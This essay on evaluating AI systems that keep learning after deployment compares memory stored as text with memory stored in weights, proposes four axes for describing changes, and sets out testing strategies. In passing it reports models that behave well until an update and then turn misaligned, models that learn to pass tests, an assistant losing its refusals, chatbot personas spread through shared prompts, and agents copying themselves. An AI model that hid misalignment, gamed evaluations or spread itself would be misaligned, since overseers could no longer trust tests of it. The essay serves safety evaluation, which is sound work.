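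Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, define levels by both how long a change lasts and where it is stored. The first level is information in the context, which disappears after the session. The second is an external store that persists, and the third is a lasting change to the system's parameters. This leaves no obvious place for parameters that change and then reset. The fast weights in a Gated DeltaNet layer belong on the third level by mechanism but on the first by duration. Kim and Kothari describe fast weights as memory specific to one sequence, which also fits the first level better.

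### Deleting a document or repairing a weight

The clearest dissent is Fazl Barez's article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), which draws the line at weights. Somebody can delete a harmful document that a model retrieves, but removing a harmful pattern the model has learned means changing its weights without damaging anything else. Barez compares this to brain surgery and says nobody knows how to do it reliably.

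Storing information in weights differs from storing it in text mainly in whether people can read the information and whether they can remove it, but these properties don't always depend on where it is stored. An adapter is unreadable, but an operator can remove it by deleting one file. People can read a model's notes, but if the model rewrites them after every session, a bad lesson can shape later notes that remain after the original line is deleted. A large store of text is also hard to check. The 40 million tokens that might cover several months of work come to roughly 30 million words, which would take a person about 2,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Software can search that much text, but only if someone specifies what to look for.

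*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same series of posts, says the risk depends most on two properties, readability and human control over updates, including the ability to roll them back. It prefers agents that store memories as text and reason about them in text. It adds that readable storage isn't enough, because people may be able to read every note and still not know how the agent searches for notes, whether they can detach the memory from the model, or whether a given note affected an answer. For example, an agent could find "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" through an opaque search and act on it without mentioning it in its reasoning.

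Text also has the disadvantage of being easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, another post in the series, notes that an agent whose character and lessons are all in text files could start copies of itself without access to any weights. According to the post, opaque memories shared by many agents are still the greater danger.

If two changes last equally long, the one stored as text is usually safer than the one stored in weights. But a note that stays in use for a year still needs testing, because reading it doesn't show how the model will act on it.

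### Side effects on refusals

Barez also argues that nothing separates the weights that hold a model's safety training from the rest. In his hypothetical example, a coding assistant called CodeBot learns from whether its users are satisfied. Some users object when it refuses a request, many for legitimate reasons. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot learns to refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

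For *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), researchers deliberately trained models to behave well until somebody updated them. These models passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), then became severely misaligned after a single update on harmless data. Further harmless training didn't repair the damage. After hundreds of gradient steps, one model with 3 billion parameters was still much less safe than before the update. The paper also reports that larger models have more capacity to hide such behaviour. The experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in models that nobody has trained to fail.

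The persistence horizon can't fully answer this objection because it describes how long damage lasts, not how widely it spreads through the model's behaviour. A model that takes gradient steps on its own layers could lose some of its refusals in every session and recover them at every reset. Something similar happened in smaller models, which became less likely to refuse after brief training just before they answered. An evaluator who tests such a self-updating model only before its first update would miss the problem.

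Text can also affect behaviour unrelated to its content. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that safeguards in current models already weaken over some long conversations, which makes jailbreaks easier. It is unclear whether weight updates affect unrelated behaviour more than text with the same content does, because nobody seems to have made a fair comparison. Until someone does, it seems sensible to test unrelated behaviour more thoroughly after weight updates, even short-lived ones.

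### When the memory resets but its effects remain

A short-lived state can cause a lasting change. Suppose an assistant misunderstands a date format during one session and saves the mistake in a company's invoice template. The operator then clears the cache and the fast weights, but every later invoice still has the wrong date. The template is part of the system's writable state and has its own persistence horizon, so the operator should list everything a session can write to and classify each item separately.

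Session logs belong on that list if the developer may train on them later. Niu and colleagues treat such delayed training as separate from test-time learning because it improves the model only offline. The two can have the same result for safety, since the next version may learn from what the assistant said even though the assistant resets after the session.

Some effects persist outside the system. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes cases in which chatbots encouraged users to share prompts that bring out the same persona in other people's chats. The persona can then spread through people and public websites, even if every conversation resets perfectly. Classifying state by its horizon doesn't help much with this, or with an email the assistant has already sent. The operator has to limit what the assistant may do and monitor its actions while it runs.

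### One long session

If a model's weight changes last "until the end of the session", we know little about their horizon unless we know how long a session can be. TTT-E2E takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens, so it takes 1,000 steps in a session of a million tokens. A model that accumulated updates at the same rate over 500 conversations of 2,000 tokens each would also take 1,000 steps. Although only the first model resets, both can move equally far from the version that the evaluators tested. An operator should therefore state the horizon in tokens, updates and days as well as sessions, and set a maximum for each.

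Long sessions have a further problem if the model learns from its own output, as TTT-E2E does. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) isolates the effect of this learning by comparing a model that does it with a control that can still attend to its generated text but discards the weight updates from it. Both keep the updates from the real text at the start.

If those updates cause the instability, as the paper's title indicates, an operator could use the same control in practice. Within a session, the model would keep what it learned from the user's document, but its own words would affect it only while they stayed in the attention window.

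### Four axes and five systems

The objections show that the horizon is necessary but not sufficient to describe a change. A fuller description needs four axes:

- Horizon: how long the change can influence outputs.
- Scope: whose sessions it can affect.
- Readability: how easily people can find out what the system has stored.
- Reversibility: how completely an operator can undo the change, and at what cost.

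The table applies them to the coding agents' notes, to Barez's hypothetical CodeBot and to three systems described earlier.

| System | Horizon | Scope | Readability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, if the server clears its memory after each session | One session | One conversation | Low | Complete at the reset |
| Coding agent with a CLAUDE.md file | Until somebody edits the file | Every agent that loads the file | High | Easy for one line, but work based on it remains |
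| Cartridge trained on a product manual | Until the operator withdraws it | Everyone who asks about the manual | Low, although people can read the manual | Easy, by deleting the Cartridge |
| RPMem | Indefinite, with gradual fading | One user | Low | Needs an earlier copy and a replay of that user's later sessions |
| CodeBot | Indefinite | All users | Low | Needs an earlier copy and a replay of everyone's later sessions |

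Only the first system in the table would count as short-lived, although its weights change far more often than those of any other system there. The Cartridge and the CLAUDE.md file are both kinds of context, but they can affect many people for months.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* uses some of the same distinctions and adds another, between bounded and unbounded updates. With unbounded updates, an agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. The distinction would be a useful fifth axis if anyone could guarantee a bound on behaviour, and not only on memory size or how far each weight moves.

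### Which state to test

The horizon largely determines which versions an evaluator has to test:

- If the state resets and sessions are short, test the starting state. Also check the reset itself by running a long session, clearing the state and comparing the result with the original.
- If the state resets but sessions can be long, test along the session as well. For example, an evaluator could copy the state after 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens and run the same tests on each copy.
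- If the state carries over, test every retained version before later sessions start from it. If those sessions can be long, also test along them.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next needs only the first kind of test for short chats, but the second for long documents. A Cartridge that never changes needs one full evaluation before release, and the CLAUDE.md file needs a new one after any important edit. RPMem and CodeBot accumulate changes, so each update produces another version to test.

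Testing every version is more practical when users share a memory than when each has their own. Suppose RPMem had a million users and updated each user's memory once a day. After 30 days, there would be 30 million versions, and testing each for one minute would take a single machine 57 years. If CodeBot released one shared update a day, there would be only 30 versions. A mistake in a shared memory can affect more people, but testing the memory takes much less machine time per person, provided that the developer holds back each update until the tests are complete.

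Barez describes CodeBot as updating continuously, which leaves no time to evaluate each version. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers might instead keep their most adaptable agents inside the company and release fixed snapshots after evaluation. For people outside the company, the agent's state would then persist without accumulating further changes. The company's own staff would still be using an agent that keeps changing.

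Readability and reversibility can help an operator decide which versions of private memories to test first. Software can screen new text notes for instructions about refusals or permissions and send only the suspicious ones for a full test. It can't screen RPMem's array in the same way, so the operator could test a random sample of users' memories, along with any that have changed unusually fast. A missed problem does less damage if the operator can quickly restore a snapshot.

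### Testing paths instead of versions

Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every update would be ideal, but consider it infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user. They propose testing a sample of the ways a system could change. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long series of sessions with simulated users, some ordinary and some hostile. At regular intervals, they would pause learning to measure each copy's capabilities and tendencies. The results would show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour and how easily an attacker could cause it. Evaluators could also use them to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change.

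The prediction might fail because small differences can grow. If a difference of one part in a million doubled with each session, it would be as large as the state itself after 20 sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where the equations are well known but long-range forecasts still fail. The system might also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulated sessions might never reach the harmful one. Well-behaved runs can't rule out either problem, however many there are, though a single pair of diverging runs is enough to prove that the first exists.

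They therefore want developers to choose update rules that make prediction easier, such as contractive rules, which bring different states closer together. A forgetting gate can have this effect: if two copies of a purely additive memory with such a gate receive identical writes, the difference between them fades like any other old content. But in use, the copies may generate different replies, which lead to different input, so their memories can separate again. Other suggestions are to limit how much experience a system accumulates, and to pause or undo learning when a monitor can no longer predict the result.

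Barez's earlier article drew the line at weights, but the paper, which he co-wrote, also counts saved text as continual learning. The article proposes limiting how far a system may drift before it needs a new evaluation, logging its updates, and giving each evaluation an expiry date. These rules could apply to both weight changes and saved text. Barez worries that continuous testing would teach a model to pass the tests, since the tests become part of its experience. Evaluators can avoid this by testing copies and then deleting them, as long as nobody trains the deployed model on the results. He also suggests separating the components that hold safety behaviour from those that learn. Fast-weight models already do this in part, because the slow weights stay fixed, but the contents of the fast weights can still change how the model responds.

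Making realistic copies is harder than making copies often. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that evaluators could generate a memory as large as one from several months of real use, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in a real memory. The post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be good enough for text memories and tightly bounded updates. It also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can ever invent whole new fields on their own, but thinks that if they can, they will need weight updates. If he is right about weight updates, a rule allowing only text memories would exclude some of the most valuable uses.

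### Objections to new tests, and what developers report

Pacchiardi and colleagues also discuss several arguments against changing how evaluators work. One is that exhaustive testing was never possible, because users can already build new agents around any released model. Another is that filters on a model's outputs would catch harmful behaviour whatever caused it. They accept that filters will remain useful, but expect filters to miss some new kinds of behaviour or detect them too late. The first argument seems to me to have some merit.

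It lowers the standard that a test of a changing system has to meet, but evaluators still get less warning from a system that changes without anyone rebuilding it than from a new agent.

People also disagree about how urgent this is. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, whereas Barez wrote in January that its large-scale use in leading models was still fairly distant. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that policymakers should already account for models that learn after release when assessing proposals. It uses "test-time training" as another name for continual learning, and a rule that did the same could cover layers that reset after each document. In the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan warns that many evaluation and alignment techniques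 assume a single static model.

Developers have published little about how they handle this for particular models. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found only one explicit discussion of misalignment that arises in one part of a deployment and spreads to others, in Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos. It found none in the documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Google DeepMind acknowledges related concerns in a general safety paper. The comparison is Redwood's reading, and newer models have since replaced several of those it covers. Redwood expects the risk to grow as developers let AI systems retain more state, for example through continual learning, persistent vector memory or access to more of a company's context.
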